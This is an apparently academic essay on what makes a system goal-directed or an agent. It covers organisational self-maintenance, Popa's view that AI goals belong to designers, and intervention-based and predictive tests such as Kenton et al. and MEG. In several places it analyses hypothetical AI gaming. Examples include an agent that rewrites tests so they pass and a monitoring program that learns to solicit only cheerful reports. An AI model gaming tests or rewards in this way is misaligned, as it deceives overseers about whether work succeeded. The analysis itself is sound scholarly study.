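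Ohmura and colleagues describe how a target could come from inside a system, but their model doesn't explain why missing that particular target would matter to the system. This is a serious gap, because self-maintenance was supposed to provide that explanation. Suppose a thermostat contained a program that turned its dial up and down according to some complicated rule. The thermostat would set its own targets and could fail to reach them, but no position of the dial would be better for it than any other.

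### A machine that looks after itself

None of this rules out artificial agents in principle. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that the three conditions do not include being alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson think a non-living system could qualify, although people still do most of the repairs on today's machines and set most of their goals.

A robot would have to do more than secure its own power to set its own norms. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger depends on its own activity to keep working, but if its battery runs out, it stays intact until somebody plugs it in. A living thing usually breaks down when its activity stops, although bacterial spores can lie dormant for years. The robot would come much closer if it also replaced its worn parts, including the parts that do the repairs. It could still get its materials from elsewhere, as a bacterium gets sugar.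 If it also adjusted its behaviour to protect this cycle, it would probably pass the test that Barandiaran and colleagues set. López-Díaz and Gershenson would also require the ability to anticipate, which they use to distinguish agency from mere goal-directedness. A system with this ability can prepare for a threat before the damage begins.

Software might do something similar by paying for its upkeep. An AI agent could take on paid work, spend its earnings on computing power, and look for more work when its balance runs low. People would still have to build and repair the computers, but most people also rely on others to grow their food. It is harder to say what would cease to exist if the agent went bankrupt. The running process would stop, but a copy of its weights could remain on a disk, and someone could use it to start the agent again.

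A machine that passed the test might still lack the goals an engineer was asking about. If the stone-stacking robot in the quarry learned to make its own spare parts, self-maintenance would give it the goal of staying charged and in working order, but not the goal of building columns, which drains its battery and wears out its joints. Similarly, an agent that rewrites tests would have rewriting them as a goal only if doing so helped to keep it running. The idea that habits can maintain themselves offers the best hope of including such goals. An agent that keeps notes from one task to the next might develop something like a habit if its notes lead it to act in ways that make it write similar notes again.

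## Do the goals of an AI system belong to its designers?

Today's AI systems do not maintain themselves, so on the organisational account any norms that apply to them must come from outside, most obviously from the people who build them. In her 2021 paper *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Elena Popa accepts that an AI system can be an agent in a minimal sense, but argues that its goals belong to the people who research, design and approve it. She concludes that moral responsibility for what the system does always lies with people.

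### Popa's argument

Her main example is a program that uses machine learning to monitor a person's mental health. It learns from the user's input which signs are warnings, and it suggests helplines. When the evidence is ambiguous, it may err on the side of caution and overestimate the risk of self-harm.

Popa starts with two things engineers mean by calling a system autonomous. Sometimes they mean only that it runs without human intervention, which is true even of a chatbot that picks its replies from a fixed list. In a more demanding sense, an autonomous system pursues goals and adapts to circumstances that nobody described to it in advance, as the monitoring program does. Popa observes that engineers who use this second definition don't specify whose goals they mean. The monitoring program's designers chose its goal of getting distressed people to seek help. The program may set itself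 further goals, but Popa regards these as sub-goals that serve the original one.

The standard philosophical theory of agency requires actions to have mental causes such as desires and beliefs, which would exclude many animals as well as machines. Popa prefers Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency, which requires a goal or norm but no mental causes. Animals meet this requirement because they have goals such as survival, whether or not they can represent them. AI systems meet it because people give them problems to solve. Popa thinks the goals would come from people even in artificial organisms that could reproduce. Scientists might give them that ability because it is cheaper than making each generation from scratch, in which case the research project would explain why the organisms have offspring.

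Her argument therefore runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system is an agent only if it acts according to goals or norms.
2. The goals and norms of AI systems come from human projects.
3. So these goals belong to people, and an account of AI agency has to mention them.
4. An account that leaves them out loses sight of the people who are responsible.

Popa uses "minimal agency" more loosely than Barandiaran and colleagues do. They require the norm to be the system's own, so they would deny that the monitoring program is an agent. Popa quotes their opening description of agency, which doesn't specify where the norm comes from. On both accounts the program has no goals of its own, but Barandiaran and colleagues' theory doesn't support Popa's claim that a system can be an agent with borrowed goals.

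Popa cites Bedau once, as a forerunner who connected goal-directedness to normative considerations. This is accurate but covers only the most general part of his view. He specifically proposed that goal-directed behaviour benefits someone or something, and did not claim that a goal belongs to whoever set the standard. The monitoring program benefits the patient, who had no part in designing it. Bedau comes closer to Popa when he accepts good intentions in place of an actual benefit, but that concession concerns whether a system has a goal, not whose goal it is.

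### Agents defined without goals

Popa's main opponents are the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define an agent by three features:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing state.
- Autonomy: it can change state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

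This definition contains no evaluative words or reference to a maker, and it implies no standard of success. But it depends on a "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to record. Someone tasting a wine and someone ordering a case of it attend to different features, so they work at different levels.

Floridi and Sanders show in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* that whether something counts as an agent depends on which of its features we take into account. If we ignore gravity and air resistance, a swinging pendulum seems autonomous. If we include air resistance, it also seems adaptive, and if we record the whistling sound it makes, it seems interactive too. It then seems to have all three features and so counts as an agent, although it is Bedau's standard example of something without a goal. More detail can also make software that learns seem less like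 an agent. A user who sees only how it interacts with its environment will find it adaptive, but a programmer who reads the code will find that it is just following rules. *From AI to Octopi and Back* adds that an octopus's tentacles meet the three criteria, but denies that they are agents.

Other critics object that Floridi and Sanders chose a level of abstraction that leaves out the designer. According to Popa, the philosopher Deborah Johnson replied in 2006 that people design computer systems and use them in a social setting, so we should call the systems moral entities but not moral agents. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) contrast the user's view of a program with the designer's. They imagine a program controlled by a table. If the program can't modify the table, they hold the designer fully responsible for its behaviour. They think the designer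 would still have strong moral responsibility even if the program could rewrite the whole table and had the kinds of learning and intentionality that would make it a moral agent for Floridi and Sanders.

Floridi and Sanders can accept much of this, because they had already separated moral agency from responsibility. They call an agent morally good if all its actions respect some threshold, and evil if any action violates it. For the monitoring program, the threshold might be that every user at high risk gets a helpline number. Somebody has to choose this threshold, so their definition of a good agent relies on the norms they left out of their definition of an agent.

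This is a problem for their account of machine morality, but it does not show that a definition of agency must mention designers. A geographer can define a dam by what it does to a river, without mentioning engineers, even though they are responsible if it bursts.

Mentioning designers would not be enough to identify agents either. *Aligned with Whom* (2022) counts AI systems, including image classifiers, as agents because people design them to pursue goals. But people also design hammers for a purpose, and Butlin's objection that an image classifier has a function without pursuing anything applies here too. Popa distinguishes AI systems from hammers partly by arguing that a hammer's shape makes its use obvious, while the causal chain in a system that learns is longer and harder to understand. That may be a good reason to describe such a system in terms of goals, but it is not much evidence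 that the system is an agent, because the causal chain in Bedau's pendulum with the waterfall and the Golden Gate Bridge is also long and obscure.

### Where a goal came from, what it is, and whose it is

Concluding that an AI system's goals belong to people because people gave it those goals conflates a goal's origin, content and owner. The origin is whatever explains why the system has the goal. The content is the outcome that the behaviour is for. The owner is whoever or whatever pursues that outcome on its own account.

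A goal can come from humans and match what they wanted, yet belong to someone or something else. Farmers bred a sheepdog's ancestors to gather sheep, and a shepherd trained the dog to do so, which explains both why it herds and what it is trying to achieve. But when it runs round the flock, gathering the sheep is the dog's goal as well as the shepherd's, and it would still be the dog's goal if the shepherd lost interest. Similarly, parents who want a doctor in the family might encourage their daughter until she wants to be one too. The ambition is then her own, even though it came from her parents and has the same content as theirs.

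Popa could reply that dogs and children have aims before breeders or parents influence them, whereas the monitoring program had none to redirect. Nahas (2025) supports this contrast in *Organisms as Agents*, where he holds that an artefact gets its purpose from its maker or user, while an organism has purposes of its own. On his account, something has a function because it contributes to an agent's goal, so artefacts can have purposes only if there are agents. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, similarly compares the ends of an AI system to the function of a bed, which doesn't come from the nature of the wood.

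This is probably the best defence of Popa, and it shows that not every purpose can be borrowed. If a knife gets its purpose from a cook, the cook's purposes can't all come from some further user. But it doesn't follow that a thing with a maker can have only borrowed purposes.

The defence also changes her argument. The dog now differs from the program because it is an organism with aims of its own, and it no longer matters that the program got its goals from people. The same program would still have no aims of its own if it had come together by accident, while an artificial organism might have some even though it came from a laboratory. Popa resists the conclusion about artificial organisms because the research project would explain why they exist and reproduce. But the dairy industry explains why there are so many cows, and a cow that searches for her missing calf is not acting on the industry's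 behalf.

Some AI researchers have proposed tests of whether a goal belongs to a system that don't depend on where the goal came from. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) proposes algorithms with which a program that follows rules and has no goals could discover that its behaviour looks as if it were directed at some goal. The program becomes goal-directed only if it then adopts that goal. This fits the daughter who comes to share her parents' ambition. It is less clear that dogs adopt goals in this way, or what a program would have to do with a goal, besides storing it, to adopt it.

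Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, argue that what an agent does, and which goals it forms, must depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. A cat that has developed a liking for pushing mugs off tables meets this condition, but a Mars rover does not, because it doesn't choose whether to explore. They think a single-celled organism also fails, because its reactions to things like light are typical of its kind rather than learned from its own experience. They concluded that language models were not yet agents, but that combining existing designs might produce one. A system that keeps notes from earlier tasks and uses them to choose new tasks would at least come closer to meeting their condition.

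Neither test depends on who made the system. If either is right, Popa may still be correct that the monitoring program has no goals of its own, but this would be because the program lacks something, not because of the role people played in making it.

### Goals that no designer chose

Popa's second premise, that the goals of AI systems come from human projects, is also less secure than it looks. She could cite a 2019 review that found few systems able to identify goals for themselves. Language model agents now routinely break a task into smaller ones, though Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) find in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* that people still mostly set the overall objective. The smaller tasks fit Popa's account easily because they are sub-goals of that objective.

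Open-ended learning is a harder case. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, describe robots whose only assigned task is to learn as much as possible. The robot generates its own signals, based on novelty, surprise or improvement in its skills, and these lead it to new goals to practise. The designers fix the form of its behaviour but leave the content open. Even if, as Popa could say, whatever the robot practises is a sub-goal of learning, the designers did not choose that sub-goal, just as parents who tell a child to find a hobby have not chosen the cello if she takes it up.

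Several people may also give one system different goals. Suppose a developer trains an agent to follow instructions, a travel company uses it to sell flights, and a customer asks it for the cheapest fare. Johnson and Verdicchio (2019) can include the customer in their account because, as Popa explains, they treat agency as shared by the designers and users, who contribute intentions, and the AI system, which contributes causes. But if the agent recommends one of the company's more expensive flights, we can't tell from everyone's intentions whether it was pursuing the company's goal or had failed to find the cheaper fare. To find out, we would need to study the agent, for example by checking whether it finds the cheaper fare when the company has nothing to gain.

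Experiments have shown that training can also produce a goal that nobody intended. Suppose the monitoring program gets a reward whenever a user reports feeling better, and it learns to ask only on days when the user seems cheerful. The designers' choice of reward helps explain this behaviour, but neither they nor anyone else wanted cheerful reports for their own sake.

Popa would call this a malfunction. She considers a similar case, in which the program classes a user as recovered too soon and stops recommending help, and she treats this as a failure of monitoring that calls for better programming or training. That is right by the designers' standard. But she also holds that the goals a system is meant to serve are crucial to explaining its behaviour, and someone who knew only that the program was meant to help people would not predict that it would go quiet on their worst days.

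Fourie explains in more detail how unintended goals arise. When a system pursues an imposed end over a long period, some means become necessary whether or not anyone specified them. Other tendencies come from chance combinations of training, user input and the setting in which people use the system. An artefact can therefore acquire goals, or something like them, that its makers did not choose, but this doesn't make them the makers' goals. Popa would have to say either that the program isn't really seeking cheerful reports, or that seeking them is a human goal even though no human has it.

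### Does responsibility depend on who owns the goal?

Popa's practical concern is the "responsibility gap" that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. He argued that the makers of a learning machine can't check everything it learns or control everything it does, so there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible when it causes harm. Popa thinks the gap appears only when we ignore human goals. She would ask which goals the machine was meant to serve and which other norms it should have met. In one of Matthias's examples, a toy robot learns to run around a flat and injures a child. Popa replies that the robot may have served the goal of entertaining the child, but it violated a safety norm that its designers should have tested for.

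Her approach also works well for the monitoring program. Overestimating the risk of self-harm makes sense if the aim is to encourage people to seek help, and the designers chose that aim. If the program fails a patient, the designers may have to answer for it, and so may the doctors who judged it suitable for that patient and the institutions that approved it. We can ask all of them what they were trying to achieve, even if nobody can trace the program's calculations.

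Almost all of this would still be true if the program had goals of its own. When a dog bites someone, we can hold the owner responsible even if they did not want the dog to bite. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold designers responsible even for a program that can rewrite all its own instructions. Having its own goals would not make the program morally responsible either, just as it does not make the dog morally responsible. Van Lier and colleagues describe a moral agent as one that can tell right from wrong and chooses to act accordingly, which requires much more than having a goal. Popa herself distinguishes minimal agency from moral agency, so she could accept that an AI system's goals are its own without excusing the people who made it.

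Conversely, the responsibility gap may remain even if all the goals belong to people, because Matthias was worried about control. Popa discusses a Mars rover that learns better ways to explore and then falls into a hole. She says the engineers should plan for such accidents in future designs, because the fall defeats the purpose of the mission, and that they would probably accept responsibility. But the engineers' responsibility for fixing the problem doesn't show that anyone was to blame for a fall that nobody could have foreseen, and Popa agrees with Matthias that we should not blame people for what they could not fully control.

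Whether a system has a goal that nobody intended still matters to an investigation, because it affects what the makers should have looked for. An inspector who thinks the monitoring program is simply bad at recognising distress will ask whether its training data included enough distressed users. One who suspects it has learned to seek cheerful reports will check when it asks its questions, and whether the designers ever checked this.

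## Can agents be identified by how they adapt to changed consequences?

One way to find out what goal a system has is to change the consequences of its actions and see whether it acts differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this contrast to define an agent as, roughly, anything that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

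Like the systems approach, this definition doesn't mention benefit. But persistence and plasticity concern how a system responds when something pushes it off course, whereas Kenton and colleagues ask whether it would still act the same way if its actions had different consequences.

### Variables and mechanisms

Suppose a mouse looks for cheese in the same place every day. If someone moves the cheese after the mouse has set off, the mouse goes hungry that day and has no chance to adapt. If someone instead changes how often the cheese is on the right, the mouse can learn over many days to look elsewhere. Both changes are interventions: they come from outside and override the usual causes. Moving the cheese once changes a variable, its position on that day, while changing how often it is on the right changes a mechanism, the rule that determines that variable from day to day. The mouse's direction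 of travel is also a variable, and its mechanism is the mouse's policy.

To look for agents, an investigator changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records whether any other mechanism responds. In most physical systems none does. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, changing how Z depends on Y makes no difference to how Y depends on X. The procedure finds an agent where a mechanism does respond to a change further down the chain, subject to two checks:

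- The response must stop if the action no longer affects anything. If it does, the system was responding for the sake of the consequences, and the action counts as a decision.
- The response to a change in some outcome must continue even if that outcome no longer leads to anything else. If it does, the outcome counts as a goal and not just a means.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. It moves as intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that tries to go right can succeed either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left, so its chance of success is

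pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Trying to go left succeeds with probability 0.30. If q changes to 0.1, trying to go right succeeds with probability 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30, and trying to go left with probability 0.70. A mouse that learns of the change, for example through repeated trials, will switch sides. It will also switch if q stays at 0.9 and the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25, because trying to go left will then usually take it right.

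The mouse therefore responds to both the cheese and the ice. But if the investigator makes the chance of getting cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the ice is. Its position was only a means to its goal, the cheese. This improves on Lee and McShea's formulas, which require the user to know beforehand where the goal is.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies the right decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy and that only agents' decisions adapt for the sake of their consequences. The proof therefore shows that the procedure will find agents of this kind if a system contains them, but not that everything that adapts in this way is an agent. The procedure also wrongly counts a robot and the person it assists as one agent if they share exactly the same goal.

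### The marble

Suppose a marble that reaches the bottom of a bowl presses a button that fires it across the room. If someone puts the marble back, it will roll to the bottom again every time, because it follows the slope regardless of what happens next. The marble is therefore not an agent, and we can conclude this without asking whether its rolling benefits anyone. The pendulum with two switchable magnets also fails the test, because the switch changes how the magnets pull on the bob, not what its swinging would achieve. Ruling out such systems answers the equilibrium problem.

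The test can mislead, however, if the investigator leaves out a relevant variable. If someone tilts the bowl so that left becomes the way down, the marble rolls left instead of right. An investigator who recorded only the direction of the roll and the marble's final height might wrongly conclude that its goal was to get as low as possible. The investigator can avoid this mistake by treating the slope under the marble as a separate variable, holding it fixed, and changing what lies beyond it. The marble will then roll into a shallow dip on the right even if there is a much deeper one on the left. Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on the choice of variables, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) cites this dependence in support of a more general claim about agency.

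### Thermostats, frozen policies and bacteria

Suppose someone replaces a heater with a cooler but leaves the thermostat as it was. When the room falls below 20 degrees, the thermostat turns on the cooler and leaves it running as the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent by itself. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have made the thermostat work the other way round, so the thermostat together with its creation process (whatever produced its policy) is an agent.

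They reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. Most trained systems would follow a different policy only if engineers retrained them in a different environment. The training process adapts to changed consequences, so a system that includes it is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally is not. Butlin disagrees about frozen networks because he thinks it is enough for agency that their outputs result from the right kind of learning.

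The motorised camera mount and the marble obey the same equation, but they differ once the creation process is included. If someone reverses the wiring of the motor, the mount will drive the camera further from level, so it does not adapt by itself. But its engineers would have programmed it differently if the motor had been wired that way from the start, whereas an ordinary marble in a bowl has no such design process behind it.

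A bacterium is probably like the thermostat in this respect. If sugar became poisonous, a bacterium whose genes fixed how it swam would swim toward the sugar and die, although natural selection would eventually favour bacteria that swam away. So the bacterium is an agent only together with its evolution, which conflicts with the view that a bacterium is itself the clearest case of minimal agency.

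Bedau's evolving crystals, taken together with the process of selection, seem to satisfy the definition in the same way. If the pieces of a split crystal dissolved instead of seeding new crystals, selection would favour crystals that held together, so the population would adapt to the changed consequences of splitting. A defender of the definition could accept this result or deny that selection among crystals is a decision, but to deny it they would need a further condition.

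### Does the creation process bring back the designer?

The definition doesn't require a designer, since a training run can adapt a policy automatically and natural selection can adapt an instinct. History matters again, as it does in theories of selected functions, but in a different way. Those theories use a trait's past effects to explain why it exists, whereas Kenton and colleagues consider what the process would have produced if the effects had been different.

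The two delivery robots have identical weights, but one was trained to reach a charger and the other to reach a mail room. With their weights frozen, neither robot is an agent. Moving the charger would have changed the outcome of the first training run but not the second, so the difference in goals belongs to the larger systems that include training. This is easier to accept than the claim that two identical robots have different goals, but it is not much help to someone who has to deal with one of the robots and wants to know what it is trying to do.

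When the process includes a designer, the decision may turn out to be the designer's. Kenton and colleagues consider a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. If people measured temperature on a different scale, the designer would draw a different blueprint, so the procedure classes the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as the goal. If the investigator leaves out the blueprint, the procedure classes the thermometer as the decision instead. For simple devices, the result with the blueprint included fits Popa's view that the goal belongs to people.

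With trained systems, the goal we identify can depend on how much of the creation process we include. An agent might rewrite tests because its training rewarded passing them. If rewriting the tests had earned no reward, training would have produced a different policy, so the agent and its training run together have the goal of getting the tests to pass. If the engineers had known that the programs were still broken, they would have changed the reward, so a system that includes them has the goal of producing programs that work. The definition allows both answers, so a safety researcher who wants to identify the unintended goal has to choose to leave the engineers out.

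### Adapting without retraining

Some systems can adapt without going back to their creation process. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) distinguish systems that adapt by retraining from those that, once told what has changed, adapt using what they already know. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment has to work out how it affects the diseases and symptoms she will see, because she cannot start again by making random decisions and watching what happens.

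Richens and Everitt prove that a system that can do this well for a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment. Their theorem covers decisions that do not themselves alter the environment, such as diagnoses. The proof works by finding the points at which the system's choice changes. Suppose it is best to isolate a patient if the chance of infection is above 0.3, and we tell the doctor that some fraction of the patients, chosen at random, have already been cured. If the best choice switches when that fraction reaches one half, the original chance of infection must have been 0.6, because

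(1 − 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.3

An investigator who knows enough of these switching points can reconstruct the causal model, including relations between causes that the system does not observe directly.

In principle, a system could instead look up the right response to every possible change in a table, but *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) points out that such a table would be infeasible in any complex setting. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition, with the proviso that systems must be "aware" of the change. It also explicitly requires an agent to represent how actions relate to outcomes. A representation can be wrong, so this version reintroduces a standard of correctness that the original test did not mention.

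### Language models within a conversation

A language model agent can adapt to changed consequences without retraining, although it looks like a frozen policy because its weights usually stay fixed during a conversation. Suppose we tell an agent that the command it has been using to save files now deletes them. A capable model will normally stop using the command to save files, and may start using it if its task is to clear the disk.

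Kenton and colleagues test a mouse by changing the consequences of its actions over many trials and checking how it behaves once it has had time to learn. If we treat successive tasks in one conversation as trials, a language model that adapts within the conversation passes this test by itself, at least for the changes it can handle. It uses the conversation as its memory and changes what it does, whereas a thermostat keeps turning on the cooler. The model is still a fixed policy responding to new input, as a thermostat is when the room cools, but that doesn't seem to disqualify it, since a mouse's brain presumably also learns according to fixed rules.

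How well models adapt varies. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a task in which the correct responses reversed without warning. In some sessions, both humans and models almost always answered incorrectly on the first trial after the switch, then recovered after that single error. The researchers selected these sessions for their accuracy on the next trial, so the result shows that models can recover this quickly, but not how often they do. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports weaker adaptation in Centaur, a language model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments. In a task with two slot machines, one paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur's preference shifted only weakly on average, and in some runs it did not shift at all.

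Slow adaptation need not count against agency, because people adapt slowly too. In a task described in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people stuck with a goal long after a better one was available. GPT-5 stuck with its goals even longer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as persistent as the human participants.

A system also needs very little to adapt to a single reversal. If a thermostat had a chip that reversed its rule whenever the room moved away from the dial setting, it would cope with the swapped heater. It would be more adaptable than an ordinary thermostat, but one extra rule is weak evidence that it is an agent. Adapting to a wider range of changes is better evidence, particularly if the system responds only to changes that affect its goal.

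Psychologists use a related test to tell goal-directed actions from habits. They train an animal or person to act for some outcome and then make the outcome worthless. A goal-directed action stops, whereas a habit continues when the usual cue appears. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes running this test on language model agents, either by removing the reward without saying so or by telling the agent that the outcome no longer has value. It cautions that a model could solve such a simple task in many ways, for instance by taking the announcement as an instruction to stop.

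A more informative experiment for the agent that rewrites tests would be to tell it that the grader will discard its edits to the tests and use fresh copies. If it starts repairing the program, it was probably rewriting the tests in order to pass. If it understands the message but keeps rewriting the tests, the behaviour looks more like a habit left over from training.

### Reading beliefs from a machine's states

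Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, identify agents without considering how they were created. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent has to infer part of the situation from what it observes. Biehl and Virgo start with a machine whose internal state changes with each input and determines its output. They look for a way to interpret each state as a set of beliefs about a hidden situation. The interpretation is consistent if each input changes the beliefs as Bayes' theorem requires, and if every output is the best action given those beliefs and some assignment of rewards. They call a machine together with such an interpretation an agent.

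In one of their examples, the machine's state is a number m between 0 and 1, read as its degree of belief that a hidden variable is A rather than B. At m = 0 it is certain of B. In the corresponding decision problem, its next action makes A and B equally likely, and a certain signal then appears with probability 0.2 under A and 0.6 under B. When the signal arrives, the probability of A should therefore be

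(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

and the machine's own rule does move m from 0 to 0.25. The calculation makes no reference to who built the machine or why. An exact duplicate with no history would have the same possible beliefs and goals, which avoids the trouble that historical theories have with accidental doubles.

The approach is too strict because it requires exact Bayesian updating, which real animals and AI systems can at best approximate. It is also too permissive, because the rewards and the hidden situation need not exist outside the interpretation, and one machine may have many consistent interpretations. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) use a related framework based only on outward behaviour, and prove that every system has at least a trivial interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs. For any deterministic system, we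 can invent a problem in which it must do exactly what it does or lose all chance of success. A thermostat wired to a cooler could then be interpreted as acting perfectly, given the belief that anything else would be fatal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they therefore question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

This result does not refute Kenton and colleagues, who ask how a policy would change, not whether some goal can be made to fit it. But it shows that a consistent interpretation is too easy to find to serve as a test for agents in the same way. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues accept a similar consequence in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025). They prove that any system that keeps itself or its surroundings within a "good set" of states can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment. This applies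 even to a doorstop, though its beliefs never change. The observer has to supply the good set, perhaps from a designer's specification for a robot or from a hypothesis about an organism's evolution. A system's origins, which Biehl and Virgo set aside, can thus still give the observer reasons to choose one goal over another.

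## Can goal-directedness be measured by how well a goal predicts behaviour?

An observer can make some goal fit almost anything a system does, so a useful test must also require something else, such as that the goal help to predict the behaviour. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. From the design stance, we assume that the system will work as designed, which is how we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without looking inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals.

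On this view, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in abundance from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires. Dennett considers the objection that this would include the lectern in his lecture room, since we could predict that it will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He excludes the lectern because the stance gives us no predictive power that we did not already have. The stance does add predictive power with a chess computer. A player usually has many legal moves but only about half a dozen worth considering, so assuming that the computer wants to win rules out most of them.

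We choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behaviour is an objective fact. Dennett uses an example to answer the objection that having a goal depends on the observer's ignorance. Martians with unlimited skill in physics could predict a stockbroker's every movement without mentioning beliefs or desires. He argues that they would still miss a real pattern, because many different movements of the fingers and vocal cords would have placed the same order.

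In Dennett's method, an interpreter attributes the desires that a system ought to have. By default, these are desires for survival, food, comfort and whatever else the system believes to be good for it, and harmful desires need a special explanation. Benefit therefore matters here, as it does in Bedau's account, but as a rule of thumb for interpreters, and Woodfield's calf is an exception to it. The formal versions of the idea drop this rule and allow any goal that someone can write as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that the system supposedly prefers.

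### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison between stances into a calculation. A device hypothesis states directly how a system responds to each input. An agent hypothesis states a utility function and derives the responses by assuming that the system usually picks the best action. If the two kinds of hypothesis start out equally probable, Bayes' theorem gives

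P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the observed behaviour, as a weighted average, and D is the corresponding figure for the device hypotheses.

The weights can favour simple descriptions, which makes sense of some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but the hypothesis that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network that chose moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is at the opposite extreme from the stone. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, but saying that the network wants to win takes only a few words.

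Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its own last move and to whatever was in front of it, which still allowed more than 10¹⁴ rules. An agent's only possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypotheses made its path more than 900 times as probable as the device hypotheses did. The agent hypotheses also predicted the path better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the minimum of 36. The method classed the triangle as a device when it ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall. It also gave a randomly moving triangle a 92% probability of being a device, although neither kind of hypothesis predicted the random moves well.

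On another run the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. It looked like a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals, and then it looked overwhelmingly like an agent. The result therefore depends on which goals the observer considers. If those goals had included following walls, the triangle that followed walls might also have looked more like an agent.

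The result also depends on how the observer penalises complexity. A broad enough set of devices includes programs that calculate the best action for a given goal, so redescribing an agent as a device adds at most a fixed amount of complexity. To distinguish agents from devices, Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. But agent hypotheses aren't penalised for planning time, so everything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals. The system's behaviour doesn't determine how heavy that penalty should be. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

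McGregor and colleagues can find trivial goals for any deterministic system, which they see as a challenge for this method. A complexity penalty helps with this problem. The goal of making exactly the moves a system makes takes about as long to describe as the moves themselves, so it has no advantage over a device hypothesis. McGregor and colleagues say their own framework doesn't yet include a way to tell better attributions from worse ones, and they suspect the answer lies in the limits on what a system can remember and compute.

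The marble in the bowl counts as a device for the same reason as the stone. Its equation of motion predicts its whole path, which the goal of reaching the bottom does not. This is a reasonable answer to the equilibrium problem, although the motorised camera mount, which obeys the same equation, also counts as a device. The answer also requires an observer who knows some mechanics. For someone who knew none, "it is trying to get to the bottom" might be the best prediction available.

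### Scoring a goal against chance

Instead of choosing between two kinds of hypothesis, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give each system a score. They call a system goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict its actions by supposing that it is optimising that function. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

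MEG = max over q of E[ Σ ( log q(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here d is the action the system takes in situation s, and n is the number of actions open to it. The sum covers all its decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows its actual policy. The model policy q predicts how a system with the goal would behave.

A utility function alone does not tell us what to predict, because a clumsy system may have the same goal as a skilful one. MacDermott and colleagues therefore build a model for every level of expected utility that a system could attain. Each model is the most random policy that attains exactly that level. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, and choosing the policy with the most entropy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its level of success.) For a single decision, the models have the form

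q(d | s) = exp(βu(d, s)) / Σ exp(βu(d′, s))

where u(d, s) is the expected utility of action d in situation s, and the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β determines how strongly the model favours better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes ever closer to always choosing the best action. The measure uses whichever β best predicts the system's behaviour, takes the average logarithm of the probability that this model gave to each action, and subtracts what random guessing would have scored.

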